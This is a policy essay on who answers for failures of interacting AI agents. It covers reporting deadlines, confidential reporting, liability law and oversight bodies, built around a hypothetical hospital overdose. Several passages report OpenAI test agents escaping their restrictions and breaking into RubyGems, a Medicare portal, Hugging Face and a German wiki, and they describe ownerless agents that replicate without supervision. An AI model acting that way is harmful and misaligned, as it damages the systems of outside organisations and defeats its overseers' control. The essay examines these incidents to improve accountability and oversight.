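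Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that if OpenAI did not tell RubyGems about the attack, the company either had still not found it in its own records or knew about it and chose to stay silent. OpenAI may also have known but not yet got round to telling anyone, since it took 29 days to report the Medicare intrusion after recording it.

### One owner and many teams

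A single company owned the agents in all three cases, so having many owners cannot fully explain slow correction. OpenAI did not need a supplier's permission to stop a test or read its own logs. But the team that saw the agents' behaviour in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in charge of incident response each knew a different part of what had happened. Thompson gives a similar example from government, in which senior officials at the FBI's Washington office ignored repeated warnings from field officers before the September 11 attacks.

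The repair in early July also suggests a drawback to describing failures narrowly, as Thompson advised. Responders who saw the problem as a set of weaknesses in one server could fix them within two days. If they had described it as agents repeatedly escaping their restrictions, they might have questioned whether the tests should resume.

Outside parties helped uncover some of these failures. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and independent researchers made the connection to RubyGems. OpenAI learned of another incident from Irregular, an outside company testing its models. We can't tell from these cases how long news usually takes to arrive, because they don't include failures that nobody has traced to their source.

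### What developers have to report

Reporting laws set deadlines for part of the loop, mainly for telling regulators.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories that develop the most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | Applies since August 2025 |
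| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Postponed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours | Due in January 2027 |

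The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI signed the full code, although the company later said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's complaint is fair for behaviour that causes no serious harm, which the code's deadlines do not cover, but it is harder to accept for a break-in at another organisation.

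California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Broadly, a developer must report an incident if it caused death or injury, if a catastrophic risk came about, or if a model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified.

These deadlines generally run from the time a company learns of an incident. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, so a five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before it sent the email. The five days would not have run from 19 June. Under such a rule, a company benefits from never reviewing its logs, unless another rule requires it to. The reports also go to regulators, who may not pass the news on. OpenAI also had no clear duty to report under Australian law. According to The Insider, the government set up a taskforce to look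 for gaps in its reporting laws, and officials thought it unlikely that the company had broken existing law.

Only one of these rules, in the AI Act, requires deployers to tell developers about a failure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must immediately inform first the provider and then the authorities. The Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk, so once the rule takes effect, a European hospital would have to tell the software firm about the bleed. If the agent was also a medical device, as software that proposes doses may well be, the EU's reporting rules for devices would largely apply instead. The AI Act does not require the deployer to tell the laboratory that trained the model.

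OpenAI has meanwhile adopted a voluntary framework and published it on 16 September with reports on six earlier cases. Employees can report misaligned behaviour to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Junior researchers now have a route to someone with the power to act, which they lacked in May. But the company still judges its own cases. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a German wiki but did not disclose it, because they did not class it as a security incident. By November, OpenAI said it had notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity, as Dickinson Wright noted.

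### Why blame can stop the news

Everything so far suggests that holding people more firmly responsible for failures would speed up correction. The main objection is that blame makes people hide failures. The person closest to a failure often knows the most about it and has the most to lose by reporting it. If fear of punishment keeps that person quiet, the fault remains and harms someone else.

A calculation shows how this might work for a company. Suppose the software firm discovers that its agent omits kidney disease. Reporting this would cost it $1 million in claims and lost sales, while hiding it would cost $5 million if anyone found out. A firm that cares only about money will report the fault if

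chance of discovery × cost if discovered > cost of reporting

which here means a chance above 20 per cent. In a chain of agents whose failures are hard to trace, the chance may well be lower.

Now suppose a stricter liability law adds $2 million to both costs. The firm will then report only if the chance of discovery is above 43 per cent (3/7), so a law meant to encourage care has made concealment more attractive. A $5 million penalty only for concealment would instead make reporting more attractive, lowering the threshold to 10 per cent (1/10).

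OpenAI has faced legal trouble since its disclosures. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits, one by a non-profit under California's computer crime law and one by Florida's attorney general against both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. A bill before the US Senate would add criminal liability. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less. But OpenAI cites its published technical report in its defence against the non-profit's lawsuit, so openness can also have legal benefits.

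In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, a researcher on organisations, studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded error rates in the best-led teams, which she had expected to make the fewest errors. Her explanation was that nurses on these teams were more willing to report and discuss mistakes, while nurses who feared their managers kept quiet. Eight units is a small sample, but the study shows why a hospital should not take a low number of reports as proof of safety.

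Besides fear, people may stay silent because they don't think an event needs reporting. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. According to the hospitals' administrators, staff had not regarded most of the missing events as something to report. Administrators may underestimate how afraid their staff are. Still, promising nurses immunity would not help much if they saw the bleed as an ordinary side effect. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its silence about the wiki. A list of events that staff must always report, such as any major bleed after an order drafted by an agent, might help more.

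People sometimes report a failure sooner because they expect to be asked about it. In the Medicare documents that Information Age describes, a representative of the responsible minister suggested advising the AI Safety Institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". But the same documents show that the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the intrusion without mutual agreement.

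### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation deals with this conflict by letting pilots report mistakes without facing the usual penalty. The American system followed a crash that better sharing of such reports might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

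The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, opened a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

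The programme has collected around two million reports. Because pilots choose whether to file them, the total doesn't measure how common a mistake is or how many crashes the programme has prevented. Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity when they reported their own mistakes, and the number of reports reportedly rose from about 15 a year to nearly 1,000. The law also made it an offence not to report, so immunity may not explain the whole increase. Both provisions fit the calculation above, since immunity made reporting less risky and the penalty made staying silent riskier.

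### When nobody is named

Removing blame altogether also has a drawback, which Thompson illustrates with the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. Its members chose not to blame individuals, and said their aim was to give the fullest account and identify lessons. A co-chair later gave a more political reason: a list of bad actors would have split the commission, and newspapers would have written about little else.

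Thompson did not think one could learn the lessons properly this way. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so anyone trying to prevent a repetition would not know which job to redesign. For example, the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke claimed that senior officials had not taken the threat seriously, and that the Bush administration had reduced his office's access to the president. If the officials were negligent, the remedy might be to replace them, but if Clarke's office had too little access to the president, new officials would have failed in the same way.

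The same question arises about the on-call staff at OpenAI who advised on 27 June that a test did not need to stop. They may have misjudged the evidence, lacked the authority to stop the test, or never heard what another team saw in May. Each explanation would need a different fix, and OpenAI could find out which is right without publishing anyone's name. In Thompson's view, investigators have to know who decided what and what alternatives they had, but "we do not have to hold them responsible for the whole disaster".

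### Separate channels for learning and blame

Thompson's argument and the aviation programme are compatible, because investigators can collect detailed accounts of individual decisions while keeping the names from employers and prosecutors. It helps if the organisation that collects the reports has no power to punish. Thompson drew a related lesson from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, after which the US government split up an agency that had both promoted drilling and regulated it.

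American hospitals can separate the channels by type of document. Under a 2005 law, they can send their analyses of mistakes to a patient safety organisation, and courts generally cannot use those analyses, though they can still use the patient's medical record. In the hospital case, the nurse could explain candidly how he came to approve an order in a few seconds, and the woman could still sue, using the draft order and the kidney tests in her record.

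The separation is never complete. A confidential report may lead a lawyer to ask for the right public document, and people in a small team can often guess who wrote an anonymous account. Staff will also stop trusting the system if a manager uses even one report against somebody. Protection that covered deliberate concealment would defeat its purpose, since people could hide a fault and report it just before it was discovered.

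Such channels seem most useful for near misses, because nobody is injured and so no victim has a claim to know who was at fault. Every bad draft the nurse corrects is a near miss. If he could report it in a few seconds without having to defend his other approvals, the software firm might learn about the missing kidney tests before a patient bled.

Companies have a weaker case than individuals for the same protection. An engineer who fears for her job may need immunity before she will speak, but her employer can still compensate the patient. A confidential report also cannot replace a direct warning. Services Australia closed its portal because OpenAI told it which system had a weakness. The agency would not have learned from an anonymised summary in a safety bulletin that its own portal was affected.

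## How law and oversight bodies assign responsibility for the whole

Once the parties know what went wrong, someone still has to decide who compensates the woman who bled and who should have been monitoring the two agents as a combined system. Lawmakers have worked mainly on compensation, while Thompson's proposal for named overseers mainly addresses monitoring.

### Ruling out one defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, as Anita Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog. If the hospital were in California, the law would cover all four organisations, and none of them could argue in court that the agent had dropped the kidney disease by itself.

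Defendants can still dispute causation, claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another party. The software firm could therefore point to the nurse's approval, and the pharmacy company to the incomplete query. Even Matthias's argument still partly applies, because a company that can't cite the machine's autonomy can argue that it was unpredictable.

AB 316 also contains no rule for dividing damages among defendants. Under California's general rule for negligence, the woman could collect all her medical costs and lost earnings from any liable defendant, but each defendant would owe only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

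### One claim against several companies

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does more for victims. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, but a claimant must still prove a defect and the injury it caused.

In a European version of the hospital case, the software firm would be the manufacturer of the triage agent. The laboratory would be the manufacturer of a component, and would be liable if its model was defective. The pharmacy agent might be a separate product or a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. A manufacturer is liable for a defective related service if it supplied the service or agreed to its use, so the firm might be liable for the pharmacy agent's mistakes as well as its own agent's.

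Companies liable for the same injury are jointly and severally liable, and they cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the patient. A third party's mistake does not reduce their liability to her either, so the firm could not pay less because the nurse approved the order. These rules protect the patient from a long argument about each company's share of the liability, and they give the companies less to gain from using the nurse as a moral crumple zone.

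She would still need to prove a defect, and each agent might have performed as its maker promised. But courts must consider how a product can be expected to interact with others connected to it, so a judge could assess the triage agent as part of a pair. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

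The Directive doesn't cover the hospital's own conduct unless the hospital substantially modified the agent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a careless party had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim that the hospital gave its nurse too many drafts therefore depends on national law, which differs between countries.

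### Duties by role

The EU's AI Act gives each role in the supply chain its own duties, which apply before anyone is hurt. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for emergency triage, start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for companies that build on it, and assess systemic risks if the model is among the most capable |
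| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, make the system accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it |
| Hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it |
| Pharmacy company | Provider of a separate system | The same as the software firm, if its agent counts as high-risk |
| Maker of a tool that searches patient records | Usually none of these | Whatever its contract with the software firm requires |

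The laboratory's duty to assess systemic risks would probably not cover the overdose. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code of practice names four risks that every developer of such models must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, but only those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. An agent's omission of a diagnosis from a summary is unlikely to meet both conditions.

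Article 25 deals with parties that change roles. Suppose the hospital had bought a general office assistant and set it to rank patients. By giving the system a high-risk purpose, the hospital would become its provider. Under an amendment adopted in June 2026, the original provider would then have to share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. But if the original provider had "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, it would owe none of this, and the hospital could have the heaviest duties and very little information.

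Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act recognises the problem of many hands but does not solve it. Companies further down the chain must rely on assurances from those above them to manage risks, and this information may arrive too late or lack the necessary detail. They may also need the technical means to monitor and override an agent's actions. When agents from different companies interact, somebody needs information about the whole network, but no single company can collect it.

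The makers of third-party tools are the hardest case for Gardhouse and colleagues. An agent's abilities and failures depend heavily on its tools, but a company that supplies one is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider. Suppose the kidney disease went missing because a search tool returned only the first 20 pages of the woman's records. The Act relies on a contract between the toolmaker and the software firm to make them exchange information. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but these would be voluntary, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts can produce the technical cooperation needed. The two companies must also know of each other before they can sign a contract.

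Patients cannot sue under the AI Act, although they can sue under other laws. Enforcing the Act is therefore up to the AI Office and national authorities, which can inspect companies, impose fines and take systems off the market.

### Vendors and customers in court

Few court rulings have yet divided responsibility between AI vendors and their customers, and the best-known American ones decided only whether a claim could proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as an agent of the employers, because he alleged that they had delegated part of the hiring decision to it by letting its software recommend some applicants and reject others. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40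 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

The case depends on discrimination statutes that define an employer to include its agents, so it would not directly help a patient given the wrong dose. But the judge's reasoning suggests that a vendor takes on more responsibility as its software takes over more of the decision. In this respect, the software firm whose AI agent drafts the order is more like Workday than like a company that sells spreadsheet software to the hospital.

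Dickinson Wright also cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida federal court in 2025 let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot's maker. The court also let the claimant pursue Google as an alleged supplier of component parts, which is roughly the laboratory's position in the hospital case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much responsibility a component supplier should bear.

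### When an agent chooses the other agents

All these approaches are easier to apply if a human chose which companies' systems would work together, but Anita Srinivasan argues that the assumption that someone did is already out of date. Suppose the triage agent has no regular pharmacy supplier. Whenever it needs a dose, it searches a directory of agents, picks one and sends it a query. Nobody at the software firm or the hospital knew the pharmacy company would be involved.

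In product liability, courts distinguish the company that assembles a product from those that supply its parts. The doctrine assumes that somebody selected the parts in advance. Here a court would have to decide whether the software firm "assembled" a product that included the pharmacy agent, although the firm never specified that agent and the assembly lasted a few seconds. The European directive raises a similar question, because the firm is liable for a related service only if it supplied the service or agreed to its use. A judge might find that the firm agreed to the use of any agent in the directory by letting its own agent search it.

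Under agency law, an employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their work because it authorised them to act. Anita Srinivasan argues that this chain of authority breaks when one company's AI agent delegates to another's without human approval. Dickinson Wright's account of the law suggests a partial answer. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, not a legal agent. The hospital would then be responsible for its triage agent's query, as it is for a letter it sends, but this would not make it responsible for the pharmacy agent's reply.

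The law on independent contractors is a better comparison. Someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, but can be liable for choosing carelessly. A court could likewise ask whether the software firm set sensible rules for how its agent chose a supplier, such as accepting only pharmacy agents that require a kidney test. Humans wrote those rules, or failed to, even if no human picked the supplier.

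Courts can also hold several companies liable together, but they need evidence of what each contributed. Anita Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require handoff logs and verifiable agent identifiers. She also wants legislators to state how to divide liability. They could choose joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

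The presumption would give the software firm a strong reason to screen the agents in the directory, and it would tell the patient whom to sue. But a small firm might be unable to pay, and the pharmacy company would face less risk of liability. Joint liability would keep both companies at risk.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require users' consent to delegation. He introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), and it concerns agents that act for individuals on large online platforms. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists a rule in the draft that would stop an agent's provider from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. The hospital's agents would probably fall outside the bill. If the rule did apply to them, somebody would have to approve every new supplier, and a busy nurse might approve suppliers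 as quickly as he approves drafts.

### Bills on hacking and on products

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would make developers and operators of agents liable, but only for hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not take reasonable precautions.

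Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points out that the existing law has a recklessness provision. That provision applies only if someone first accessed a computer intentionally and without permission, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The bill focuses on what the company should have guarded against rather than what it intended. It would not apply to the overdose, since neither agent broke into anything. If the triage agent had broken into the pharmacy company's server to get a faster answer, the developer and the operator could both be liable, and neither could clear itself just by blaming the other.

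The bill had not become law by late November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dated 18 November, lists it among the proposals the next Congress may take up, and warns that divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

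Another Hawley bill, the AI LEAD Act, would cover injuries like the woman's. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, the bill would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by one could bring product liability claims. Its table of contents on Congress.wiki lists separate sections on developers' liability, deployers' liability, and "unconscionable liability limitations". The limitations section could matter a great deal to a hospital whose contract with its supplier makes the hospital responsible for every error.

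### Agents that nobody owns

Every rule so far needs a company to sue, fine or inspect. Harvard Magazine describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain for agents that may have no such company. The three borrow from medieval English law on animals and sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
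|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot | "Fox": an open model that thousands of people have copied and modified |
| High risk | "Pit bull": a system that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents without supervision |

In the animal analogy, the hospital's triage agent is a pit bull, so its owners would face closer regulation and be liable for harm. The law would mostly tolerate the risk from foxes, but could still hold a creator liable for malice or extreme carelessness. European product law handles some foxes differently. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it. The patient can then sue the company even if nobody can find the volunteers who wrote the code.

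The three want rules that keep ownerless agents, the "wolves", away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags", data that identify an agent's owner, permissions and abilities. A pharmacy agent could refuse queries from an agent without a tag, much as a pharmacist refuses an unsigned prescription. This puts some of the burden on whoever deals with the agent, which is sensible if nobody takes responsibility for it. However, a tag helps only if the named owner still exists and can pay.

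Weinstock also suggests holding untraceable agents liable as the law holds corporations liable, backed by insurance pools or public compensation funds. But a corporation has assets to lose and directors who can change what it does, while an agent with no money and no owner would be an extreme case of a judgment-proof defendant. A fund would compensate victims, but it could not give the agent's absent creator a reason to take care. In the Hugging Face attack, which the article offers as one version of the wolf scenario, OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but investigators traced them to the company within days, so the agents were not really ownerless.

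US legislators have taken up the idea of tags in the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding, verifying and shutting off agents on a network. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, the sponsors warn that a vendor may bring an agent into an organisation's network without the organisation knowing, and Lawler mentions hospitals. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

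### Thompson's design responsibility

Even a perfect liability rule does not give anyone the job of looking at the hospital's two agents together. Thompson had a similar worry about organisations, because the harm that individual blame could not account for often came from how they were set up.

Looking for whoever designed the faulty structure runs into the same problem, because many people shaped it over many years and some have left. Thompson therefore proposed assigning responsibility for overseeing the structure from then on. Investigators would first separate individual mistakes from structural defects. A named person or body would then be appointed to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If another disaster followed, we would know whom to blame for leaving the defect in place, even if many people caused the disaster.

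The overseers need independence and knowledge. Thompson connects these to his conditions for individual responsibility, because an overseer under pressure can plead compulsion and one that knows too little can plead ignorance.

An oversight body needs both independence from an organisation and knowledge of it. These requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best usually learned about it by working there, and they often get their information from friends who work there. Experts who regulate an industry tend to share its outlook even if they don't want a job in it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the national commission suggested adding a citizens' advisory council, whose members would give more weight to the people a mistake could harm. Thompson calls this horizontal oversight, because neither body supervises the other. Vertical oversight, in which one body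 supervises another, raises the question of who oversees the supervising body.

His example of how to limit that regress comes from the financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge the safety of the securities they wanted to sell, and an agency that gave poor ratings risked losing clients. The US Senate voted for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new security. Banks would still have paid for the ratings, but they could not have shopped for a favourable one. The board would have set standards and chosen the agencies without having to rate anything itself. Legislators dropped the idea from the final law.

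For the hospital, the overseer might be a small joint board with a pharmacist, an engineer from each company and a patients' representative. It would need the right to send test queries through both agents, read the messages between them and suspend the connection. It would then be fair to blame its members if they never ran a test case involving a patient with kidney disease.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

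Auditors of AI companies resemble Thompson's overseers, and in 2026 politicians and laboratories proposed several forms of auditing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new ones. The companies have also made voluntary promises about internal controls and outside auditors in a White House accord. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies that are only "morally bound" could simply stop being bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

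A legal duty may not be enough either. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could judge for themselves whether the law covered their tool, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. This discretion also means that the oversight fails Thompson's test of independence.

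In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators should know more than an annual auditor, since they could see problems in training that the auditor would miss and could learn which staff to ask. Their independence is less certain, because a laboratory that invites them can also restrict what they see or ask them to leave. OpenAI, for instance, chose which week of events the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack would examine.

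Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, where they work every day. The Commission pays them, and the plant's owner cannot dismiss them. The Commission has normally moved them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. AI evaluators could have similar protection if a public body chose and paid them, or if a board like the one proposed for rating agencies assigned them and the laboratories covered the cost.

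A public body would first have to find people with the right skills. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for senior technical staff.

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit evaluator | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, some above $724,000 |

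The AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025, while METR employed 30 people to study a much narrower set of risks. An agency that pays a quarter of the market rate may attract committed people but will struggle to keep enough of them. It then has to rely on the companies for information, the dependence Thompson warned about.

Evaluators inside a laboratory would also oversee only that laboratory. They might learn that its model shortens long documents too much, but they would never see the hospital, the pharmacy agent or the nurse's queue. Thompson wanted someone to watch the structure that connects the parts. Gardhouse and colleagues come closer to this when they suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report, although that body would also need the staff to use it.

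### Scapegoats and complacent colleagues

Naming one responsible party may only create a scapegoat. The hospital could appoint a "head of AI safety", give her no access to either company's agent, and dismiss her after the first overdose. In one of Thompson's examples, the commission on the September 11 attacks proposed a National Intelligence Director who would be personally responsible for coordinating the agencies, but the office never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

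Thompson's scheme guards against this in principle, because the overseers answer only for overseeing. The engineer who dropped a safety check is still responsible for dropping it, and the overseer is to blame only if she could have found and corrected the weakness. In practice, the public may not make this distinction after a death. An overseer could protect herself by making each request for access or changes in writing and copying a regulator. If the pharmacy company had refused a joint test, the record would show that the refusal was its own decision.

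The opposite worry is that when one body is responsible for the whole, everyone else relaxes. Investors, banks and the government all relied on the judgements of rating agencies, which gave top marks to some of the riskiest securities. The AI Act allows a little of this, because a company that rules out high-risk uses owes no help to a customer who becomes the provider. In experiments, however, naming a safety lead made teams of AI agents safer. Unlike such a lead, a joint board could not make repairs itself, so the companies would have to stay careful.

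How much the companies relax depends on whether the board's oversight replaces their duties or adds to them. If the software firm remained liable to patients after the board approved its agent, it would still have a reason to do its own testing. The board could also check for complacency by occasionally sending each company's agent an unannounced test query with the kidney result missing, and seeing whether that company's staff noticed before the board told them.
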